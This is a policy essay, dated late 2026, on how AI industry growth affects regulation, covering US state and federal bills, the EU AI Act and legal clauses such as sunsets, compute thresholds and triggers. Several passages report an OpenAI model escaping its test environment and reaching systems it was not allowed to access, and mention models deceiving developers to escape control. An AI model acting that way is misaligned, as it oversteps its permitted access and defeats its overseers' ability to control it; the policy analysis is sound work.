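As part of his evidence that rules need not slow companies down, he credits environmental standards with helping to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Cars are a loose comparison for AI research, and the delay depends heavily on the rule. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a new law requires a month of testing before each release. If research on the next model continues during the tests, the lead falls to five months and stays there. But if a law slows the research itself by 10%, the six-month lead disappears in five years.

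The best reply to the argument that AI rules would erode the lead over China is to ask how each rule would affect that lead. Rules that protect children from harmful chatbots barely affect it, and rules that prevent the theft of model weights help preserve it. The argument is strongest against limits on frontier research, where a government has to weigh the value of a few months' lead against the danger of building systems that nobody can control. An agreement with China would ease that choice, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

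A government that accepts any foreign competitor as reason enough not to tighten its AI rules will never tighten them, because there will be a foreign competitor every year. The companies will also have more money each year to repeat this argument.

### Compared with colleges, phone companies and pharmacies

AI companies are in some ways harder to regulate than the older industries. US officials were able to bring down Corinthian Colleges by delaying its federal payments, but few officials have that kind of power over AI companies, which get most of their money from private customers and investors. Unlike a pharmacy, which has to operate where its patients live, an AI company can also serve a country from abroad or threaten to leave it. Altman raised the possibility of leaving the EU in 2023.

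The leading AI companies are also growing faster than Australia's student loans did. The loans roughly doubled each year before the government stepped in, whereas Anthropic's revenue doubled almost four times in one year. Its lobbying only about tripled, so its political organisation is growing more slowly than its revenue. Olson would expect this of a young industry, and reformers may have more time than one would guess from revenue alone.

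Other differences favour reform. AI companies are fighting each other over regulation, while Telmex faced mostly weak rivals. The public already distrusts the industry, and most users could switch to another supplier if a government punished one company. AI companies are in this way like the Indian mobile operators of 2008, which were young, replaceable and surrounded by strong competitors. But India's Supreme Court could remove those operators by cancelling their unlawful licences. AI companies have no such licences, so a government that wants to restrain them will usually have to pass a new law.

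## What has happened when governments tried to tighten AI rules?

If Callander is right, each year of industry growth should make it harder to pass the new laws that AI regulation requires. The record since 2024 is short, but the industry has grown fast enough in that time for the record to provide an early test.

### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's main bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. A year later Newsom signed the second, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

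| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish one and follow it |
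| Release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm | No restriction, but publish a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down completely | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Data centres | Operators of large computing clusters must check who their customers are | No duty |
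| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but fewer employees qualify |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

The duties that survived mostly make companies disclose information, while those removed would have let the state interfere with a model or required someone outside the company to check it. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $20 million to $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

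OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress. Lobbying changed the bill before the vote. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, partly in response to a letter from Anthropic. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

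Newsom gave a different reason for the veto. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of where companies used them, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of academics for advice. SB 53 largely follows their 2025 report, which recommended disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The academics may have been right that a state should learn more before it imposes stricter duties, so the difference between the two bills isn't a reliable measure of the industry's influence.

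SB 53 is a weaker version of SB 1047, but it still tightened the rules, because California previously had no safety law for frontier models. Anthropic endorsed it. A company that already publishes a safety plan has little to lose from a law that requires its rivals to publish one too.

### New York and Colorado

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban on release, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text close to SB 53.

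Parts of the New York law are still stricter than California's. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the state's financial regulator gets a new office to oversee developers. In the long run, the office may matter more than the size of the fine, because its staff can learn about the companies before the next reform. The law takes effect in January 2027.

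Colorado went further in loosening its rules. Its 2024 AI Act covered ordinary uses of AI rather than frontier models. Companies that used AI to help decide who got a job, a loan or a home had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination and had to assess the system's effects. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law replaces the duty of care and compulsory assessments with notices, explanations and a chance for human review of the decision.

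Technology companies lobbied against the Colorado act, as did local start-ups, employers and schools that expected to pay for the paperwork. Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the law when he signed it. The opposition resembles Callander's account in one respect, because the opponents had voters in every district. But most of them were customers of AI companies, and the outcome would not have changed much if a few of the AI developers had not lobbied.

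### The attempt to ban state AI laws

While states were passing these laws, some Republicans in Congress tried to stop them through preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of lower ones. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of its tax and spending bill. Senate rules limit what a budget bill may contain, so the Senate Commerce Committee proposed making compliance with the ban a condition of receiving funding from a federal broadband programme, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

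On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise between two Republican senators had collapsed the day before and the ban was clearly going to lose. Even its main supporter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Still, the industry's allies had lost on a question that the AI companies cared about a great deal. That autumn they tried to pass the ban through the annual defence bill and failed again.

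President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and states with such laws could lose some of their broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the threat depended on the courts. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado replaced the law the following month. Legislators had been looking for a way to rewrite it since 2024, so the lawsuit probably affected the timing more than the decision.

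### How the White House changed course

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Tom's Hardware reported that it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift that followed among officials who had spent months dismissing such risks and trying to preempt state safety laws. By May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

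The resulting executive order, issued in June, was cautious. It asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release (Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026)). The order also stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

Six months later the scheme looked much less voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. A White House task force on superintelligence has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Audits are one of the duties that California dropped. So the federal government has tightened its treatment of the largest AI companies without a new statute, while they were growing fastest.

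This kind of tightening is fragile. The next president could drop it as easily as the Education Department dropped the gainful employment rule, and a company that refused to cooperate could point out in court that the June order disclaimed any power to license models.

It may also suit the incumbents. Fortune (2026) reported in August that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed their framework for frontier models. Smaller developers and those who publish their models' weights worried that customers would prefer closed models that had the government's approval. Their complaint fits Stigler's argument that regulation tends to serve the industry it regulates. But the framework reportedly covered only closed frontier models, so the large companies bore the burden of the reviews, and any advantage to them would have to come from the reputation that approval gives.

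### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

Two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered the companies preemption in exchange for federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) sets out the terms:

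- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, the security of model weights and the company's own internal use of its models.
- Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.
- For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI.

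The draft would have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, it would have left in place laws on companion chatbots and laws that apply to every industry. The federal replacement was weaker than the state laws in some ways but stricter in others. A developer that breached its duties for 60 days could owe $60 million under the draft, compared with $1 million in California if the state treated the breach as one violation. The draft also allowed an incident to count as serious even if it had not yet harmed anyone. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that this definition left out models that deceive their developers to escape control, which the state laws include.

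Safety groups objected mainly to preemption. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but that the harm from its preemption would outweigh the good done by the rest.

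There is a reasonable case for a federal ceiling, because a developer sells the same model in every state and fifty different sets of rules would add cost without making the model any safer. The objection is that if Congress passes weak duties and never revisits them, states cannot correct the mistake until the ceiling expires.

In July the sponsors conceded part of this by introducing a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have displaced only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. In the same week, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and accessed systems it should not have been able to reach. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, cited the escape as a reason to pass the bill, and other members proposed a power to shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill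 Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

Neither bill advanced quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September, committees had approved eleven AI bills and the House had voted on none of them. Baumgartner and colleagues found that most bills in Congress stall like this, whether or not an industry opposes them.

In November, Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in force. In about eighteen months, the leading proposals in Congress had gone from a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a three-year ban, then to a ban on new state laws on three subjects, and then to a minimum standard that states may exceed. The industry became far richer over the same period, but its influence appears to have fallen, at least on this question.

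### What the midterms changed

The Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 upended Republican plans for preemption, as *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reported the next morning. The election cannot explain the whole retreat, because the sponsors had already narrowed their proposal in July.

Hashim (2026) thinks in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong legislation is now much more likely, even though AI decided few votes. AI policy may therefore change for reasons that have little to do with AI. Estonia's pharmacy reform was similarly saved because an opposition party wanted to defeat the government.

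Democrats will control the committees and the agenda from January, but they will not be able to pass a frontier AI law alone in 2027. On the morning after the election, Hashim expected them to win as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required to bring a bill to a vote in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override him.

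### The bills pending in December 2026

Three proposals were under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (D) | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | Representatives Jacobs (D), Beyer (D) and Maloy (R) |
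| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Developer needs approval | Model must meet federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act would end the permissive default for frontier models. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, it would replace an exemption with a specific permit. A regulator would no longer have to prove that a model is dangerous before acting. Companies would also need the government's approval, as Australia's colleges did when the government made them apply again.

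The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest in other respects. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and again before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities, and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

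People disagree about who should do the testing, and both sides have a point. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that the technology moves faster than any law can, and that a competitive market of verifiers would adapt better than fixed rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) had earlier said, in comments on a plan for compulsory evaluations, that there are only about five frontier developers. It suggested that with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Either way, a regulator without enough staff will delay releases or approve them without proper checks.

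Most of the SAFE draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. If the president signed it in March 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028, two months before a presidential election. That leaves a long time to ask for a postponement.

All three proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Their only Republican sponsor is on the SAFE draft. Hashim nevertheless predicts that a bill on frontier models will pass in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might sign it. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a more cautious view from the journalist Casey Newton, who recalls that Congress debated social media for years after 2016 without passing meaningful rules. Newton's comparison is a fair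 warning, but in 2016 no president was already reviewing social media products before their release.

The companies are trying to shape the rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

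Anthropic's draft bill would preempt some state laws and let developers pay the evaluators who inspect them, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. Steamboat owners also paid their inspectors under the 1838 law, with poor results. Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had made openly since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. If even the company that pays for safety campaigns prefers a narrow power to block models, reformers should not count on the industry's divisions to produce a strict law. But all three pending proposals are stronger than Anthropic's, and two of them appeared after it.

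### Europe's strict early law

The European Union, unlike the United States, passed a broad AI law early. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules were to begin in stages. Bans on a few practices began in February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The largest group of duties, for "high-risk" uses of AI in fields such as hiring, credit and education, was due to begin in August 2026.

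In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties, as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Under the deal the European Parliament and the member states reached in May 2026, these duties begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The package also eases the rules for some medium-sized companies. It tightens the act in one place, by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

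American technology companies and the US government had criticised the act, but much of the pressure came from inside Europe. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Some member states also wanted a pause. They had a practical argument, because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. The missing standards make this case a poor test of a government's resolve.

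Strict early law can therefore be weakened before it takes effect. But the duties for general-purpose models, which fall on the companies whose power worries Callander most, had already taken effect and largely survived. They had been the target of heavy lobbying during the original negotiations, and in 2025 Meta refused to sign the code of practice that explains how to meet them.

### How well the theory fits

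Callander's theory fits the details of the laws better than it fits the overall move toward stricter rules. In 2024 neither the US federal government nor any state had binding safety duties designed for frontier models. By the end of 2026 states had passed several laws, the White House was reviewing models before release, and the bills in Congress went well beyond the one Newsom had vetoed. We would not expect this if growth steadily closed the window for tightening rules. But before their laws took effect, California and New York each removed the power to stop a release, the provision that would have cost the companies most.

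The best alternative explanation is that officials learned faster than the industry could organise. They learned about Mythos from its developer's tests and about the OpenAI escape from a failed test, so neither discovery required years of widespread use. Fast growth may have brought this evidence sooner, but it would do less to reveal harms that build up slowly, such as damage to children's learning or gradual job losses.

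The laws that were weakened most, in Colorado and Europe, regulated how thousands of ordinary businesses use AI. Rules for the few frontier developers were weakened less. Under Olson's theory, we would expect the opposite, because a few rich companies should be the easiest group to organise. But the frontier developers disagree with each other and can afford to comply, while the businesses that use AI are in every constituency and can truthfully complain about the cost. With so few laws to compare, the pattern could be a coincidence.

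The time between a law's passage and its start date may also explain the different outcomes. California's SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it. Colorado's act had a gap of about 20 months and the EU's high-risk duties had one of two years, and both were postponed before they took effect. SB 53 was also milder, so companies had less reason to attack it, but within the EU's act, the duties that started earlier also fared better. The SAFE draft's 18-month gap would be long enough to put it at risk of postponement.

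The next Congress will be a harder test than any so far. If the industry's power is decisive, Congress may still pass a law, but it will probably first remove the approval requirement and the liability for a model's actions, as New York removed its ban on release.

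## Which legal clauses keep a permissive rule open to change?

If the next Congress passes a weak AI law, a later one may want to strengthen it. Congress leaves most policies alone for years at a time, so a lot depends on what happens under the first law if no second law passes. Its drafters can choose that default.

| Clause in the first law | What happens if the legislature does nothing more |
|---|---|
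| Sunset clause on a permission | The permission ends |
| Sunset clause on a duty | The duty ends |
| Grandfathering with no end date | Existing firms or products stay exempt |
| Delegated power | An agency can still change the rule |
| Federal floor | States can still pass stricter laws |
| Federal ceiling | States remain unable to pass stricter laws |
| Trigger | A stricter duty begins once a stated event occurs |

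### An expiry date for the permission

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Firms that benefit from a permissive rule normally only have to block attempts to change it, but with a sunset clause they must win a vote to keep it. Baumgartner and colleagues found that money seems to help more in stopping a change than in obtaining one, so a sunset clause should weaken incumbents.

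The US Internet Tax Freedom Act shows how a temporary rule can become permanent. In October 1998 Congress banned new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, but let states that already taxed it continue. The ban was meant to protect a young industry from a patchwork of state taxes while governments worked out a uniform system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021). That system was never created. Congress extended the ban eight times before making it permanent in February 2016, according to Taxgirl's *Congress Makes Internet Access Tax Ban Permanent* (2016).

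At least one renewal was contested. Before the ban was due to expire in 2007, Congress spent months debating whether to extend it, make it permanent or let it end, and the extension also changed the law's definitions (The Tax Adviser (2015)). Opponents had a reasonable case for letting it end. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should End, Not Extend, the Ban on State and Local Taxation* argued that states should decide whether to tax internet service like other services.

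Later renewals received much less attention. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2015) lists three in late 2015, one of which lasted 11 days. The other two were in government funding bills, so a legislator who wanted the ban to end would have had to vote against the whole budget. Congress then made the ban permanent as part of a trade bill, which the Senate passed 75 to 20, according to The Tax Adviser's *Ban on state and local internet tax*. That vote is weak evidence of how many senators wanted a permanent ban.

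Senator Dick Durbin held up the permanent ban until the majority leader promised a separate vote on another internet tax bill (24/7 Wall St.'s *Internet to Remain Free from Taxation* (2016)). Durbin represented Illinois, one of only seven states that still had revenue from the tax to defend. Those states could keep collecting the tax until June 2020.

The tax ban was a temporary form of preemption, so it is the closest precedent for the three-year ban on state AI laws in the June 2026 draft. After three years, AI developers would have organised their work around a single set of rules, and a renewal would have seemed like no change. But the tax ban saved every subscriber money, and the Congressional Research Service thought it probably helped poorer people get online. A ban on state safety laws offers voters no benefit as tangible. The draft would also have suspended laws already in force,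 so California, like Illinois, would have had a reason to resist renewal, because its own law could take effect again once the ban expired.

A sunset clause can also end a strict rule. From 2007 a US programme required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the programme lapsed. If the expiring rule had been a permission for the plants, they would have lost it through the same obstruction. Reformers who want a sunset clause should therefore attach it to the permission and leave the safety duties without an end date.

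Congress cannot force a later Congress to hold a separate vote on renewal, but it can set an expiry date far from the usual budget deadlines and require a public report a year before the rule expires, so that opponents have time to organise. A determined majority could still hide the renewal in a larger bill.

### A liability shield with no expiry date

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has no sunset clause, so the companies that depend on its protection have never had to win a vote to keep it. Under the section, an online platform is not legally the publisher of what its users post, so someone defamed by a post can usually sue the author but not the platform.

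Congress has made one major change to Section 230's liability shield, removing protection in 2018 for some claims about sex trafficking. Technology companies resisted at first, but Facebook and the industry's main trade association accepted a revised bill, which the Senate passed 97 to 2. Section 230 could therefore be changed, but the change came 22 years after the law was enacted and concerned a crime that few legislators would want to appear to defend.

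Some legislators now want to add an expiry date to Section 230. In 2024 the Republican and Democratic leaders of a House committee proposed that it expire at the end of 2025, to make platforms negotiate a replacement, but Congress did not pass their plan. In December 2025 Durbin and the Republican senator Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal the section two years after the bill's enactment. These legislators must now overcome the companies' opposition in Congress to set a deadline. A sunset clause in the original law would have set one while the companies were small.

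It is less clear that such a deadline would have produced a better law. Congress might have renewed Section 230 as routinely as it renewed the tax ban. Small websites also rely on its protection, and the risk of losing it at each renewal could have deterred their investors. Still, each renewal would have given critics a chance to ask for amendments, as the 2007 tax renewal did. As Tullock's argument implies, an expiry date would also have reduced investors' losses from a later change.

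### Old chemicals and old AI models

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated the about 62,000 chemicals already on the market differently from new ones. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days in advance. For an existing chemical, the EPA had to write a regulation before it could demand tests. To justify the regulation, the EPA had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, which was hard to do without tests.

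No one had to test or restrict the old chemicals unless the EPA acted first. Over the next forty years the EPA required tests on only about 200 of them and restricted five. It banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later because the agency had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome remedy.

Congress finally reformed the law in 2016 with support from chemical manufacturers, who wanted a national law to limit the restrictions that several states had begun to impose on their own. The EPA must now evaluate existing chemicals for safety and keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way. Each takes about three years, so evaluating all 62,000 chemicals 20 at a time would take more than 9,000 years, although most probably don't need a full evaluation and many are no longer in use.

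The European Union showed that a legislature can exempt existing products without creating such a backlog. Under its 2007 chemicals law, REACH, companies had to submit safety data on existing chemicals by 2010, 2013 or 2018, depending mainly on the quantity they made or imported. A company that missed its deadline lost the right to sell the chemical. By the last deadline, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. Many files had gaps, but companies had to produce the information, and regulators could ask for it without first proving a risk.

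The EU's AI Act gives general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Two years covers much of a model's commercial life, so this exemption probably does little harm, except in the case of open-weight models that people keep using.

The exemption for high-risk AI systems is much broader. A system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its provider significantly changes its design. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk duties would also move the cut-off for this exemption, giving companies more time to put exempt systems on the market.

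Software changes more often than chemicals do, so many exempt AI systems may lose their protection within a few years. But a provider that wants to stay exempt has a reason to avoid large improvements, including safer designs, or to present them as a series of minor updates. Setting a date when all exemptions end would remove most of this incentive. The date should not be too distant, since Estonia's pharmacy chains used their five-year transition to wait for repeal.

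### Who can move the 10²⁶ line?

California's frontier safety law, SB 53, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The count includes initial training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results), according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Computing power is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do, which is what legislators care about.

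Better training methods let companies get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The law covers a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in the first year, but not an equally capable model that takes about 7 × 10²⁵ a year later or 2 × 10²⁵ the year after that.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points to a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, so these models would already fall below SB 53's compute threshold.

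Anthropic may still be subject to SB 53, because training a single model above the law's threshold makes a company a frontier developer. A reply to the post suggests that Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded that threshold. But the law requires a company to publish a report before release only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic could legally release a very capable model below it without a report.

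The law requires a yearly review of its definitions because they are expected to go out of date, but it does not let an agency change them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. The legislature can then pass a new law or ignore the advice. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, and any new number it put in the definitions could be out of date by then.

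Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change its definitions by regulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of that power alongside several new exemptions. The table compares the final law with *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed, and the EU's AI Act.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
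|---|---|---|---|
| Computing line | 10²⁶ operations, plus a cost test | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Who can move it | A state agency, by yearly regulation that a new board approves | The legislature, after yearly advice | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| Can officials cover a model below the line? | Only by changing the definition | No | Yes, by a Commission decision |

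In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings additional duties. The Commission must update this threshold when technology makes it necessary, using a delegated act, a rule it writes under authority granted by the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then normally have three months to object. If neither does, the new threshold becomes law. The Commission's authority lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it, so the EU keeps its ability to update the rule even if it does nothing.

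This flexibility has practical limits. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects the computing threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" implies, because officials with limited staff need a simple way to decide which models to examine. He also notes that newer models can become more capable by using extra computation while answering a question, which a count of training operations may miss. The Commission can cover such a model individually, but must first identify it.

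Lowering California's computing threshold to the EU's would cover more models, and perhaps more small companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made this objection to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. He said leading models used about 100 times that much computing. Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests that this figure is much too high for most Claude models. It also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check who is above a computing threshold.

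SB 53 already addresses much of Sacks's concern by applying most duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Lawmakers could keep that condition if they lowered the computing threshold. But the condition is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a well-funded company that has spent several years developing its first product could release a dangerous model without counting as large.

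### Agencies can loosen rules too

Delegated power lets officials tighten a rule without another vote in the legislature, and it usually lets them loosen it the same way. The US Education Department wrote the 2014 gainful employment rule under delegated power and repealed it under the next president. The European Commission could raise or lower the AI Act's computing threshold. Companies that lose in the legislature can therefore try again with the agency, where fewer people follow the decisions.

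One remedy is a clause that lets an agency tighten a rule but not loosen it. US law forbids the Energy Department to weaken an efficiency standard it has set for household appliances. In January 2001 the department required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The next administration tried to reduce this to 20%, but a federal appeals court blocked the change in 2004.

A legislature could similarly let an agency lower a computing threshold for AI but not raise it without new legislation. Mistakes would then be hard to correct. If the lower threshold turned out to cover hundreds of harmless models, the agency would have to keep supervising them until the legislature acted. Officials may also hesitate to lower the threshold if they know they cannot raise it again.

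One advantage of SB 53's weaker arrangement is that a hostile governor cannot raise the threshold without the legislature's agreement. This protects the law from being loosened but not from becoming obsolete, which is the greater danger if models keep needing less computation. The department must also align its advice with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes, so a weak federal definition could influence California's even without preemption.

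### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor lets states pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and a federal ceiling does not. The choice matters most if Congress passes weak rules and never revises them, because states could then tighten the rules only under a floor.

The arguments for a single national standard go beyond the cost of following fifty sets of rules. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that states often lack the technical staff to enforce what they pass. It also describes a "Sacramento Effect", in which companies design their products for California because its market is so large, leaving voters in smaller states with rules they had no say in.

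State laws on frontier models have so far conflicted little. The three states with such laws, California, New York and Illinois, all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer can meet similar duties with much of the same paperwork. The case for uniformity is stronger for laws on everyday uses of AI, such as hiring, because those laws affect many small companies that sell in several states.

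State laws can also give industry a reason to accept federal ones. Chemical manufacturers supported the 2016 reform partly because they faced a growing number of state restrictions. If the 1976 law had barred states from setting stricter rules, manufacturers would have had much less to gain from replacing it. If Congress blocks state AI laws before it has written strong federal duties, AI companies will already have what they want most and will lose their main reason to negotiate.

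The 2016 chemicals law also offers a compromise. When the EPA formally begins to evaluate a high-priority chemical, states must generally stop adding new restrictions on it. If the EPA misses its deadline, they can resume. Once the EPA finishes, its decision limits what states can do about the risks it considered. States therefore lose power over a chemical mainly when the federal government is acting on it. An AI law could similarly let states require outside audits, for example, until a federal regulator begins carrying them out.

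The wording of a ceiling matters as much as its existence. The Internet Tax Freedom Act also forbids taxes that discriminate against online commerce, but courts have interpreted its limits on states narrowly. In 2019 an Illinois court let Chicago apply its 9% amusement tax to streamed films and music, although the city taxed some offline entertainment differently. Companies that win a ceiling may still face years of lawsuits about what it covers. A floor leaves less to dispute because states keep their powers, though they may not use them.

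The revised FRONTIER Act sets a minimum standard and adds a new category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

### Duties that wait for a trigger

A legislature unsure whether strict rules are necessary can write them now, to take effect only if a specified trigger occurs. The trigger might be an amount of computation, a capability such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, or an actual harm. The companies and the legislature then settle the argument before anyone knows which company the rules will affect or how much money will be at stake. This is probably the most direct legal answer to Callander's race between learning and power.

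A trigger based on harm is the easiest to justify but also the most likely to come too late. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Nobody was hurt, but an early trigger should catch warnings like this escape.

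A capability trigger can work sooner, but someone has to measure the capability, and at present companies mostly do this themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name the dangerous capabilities in their own safety frameworks and decide how and when to test for them. In one kind of test, novices attempt steps towards a biological attack with and without the model's help, and researchers measure how much the model improves their success.

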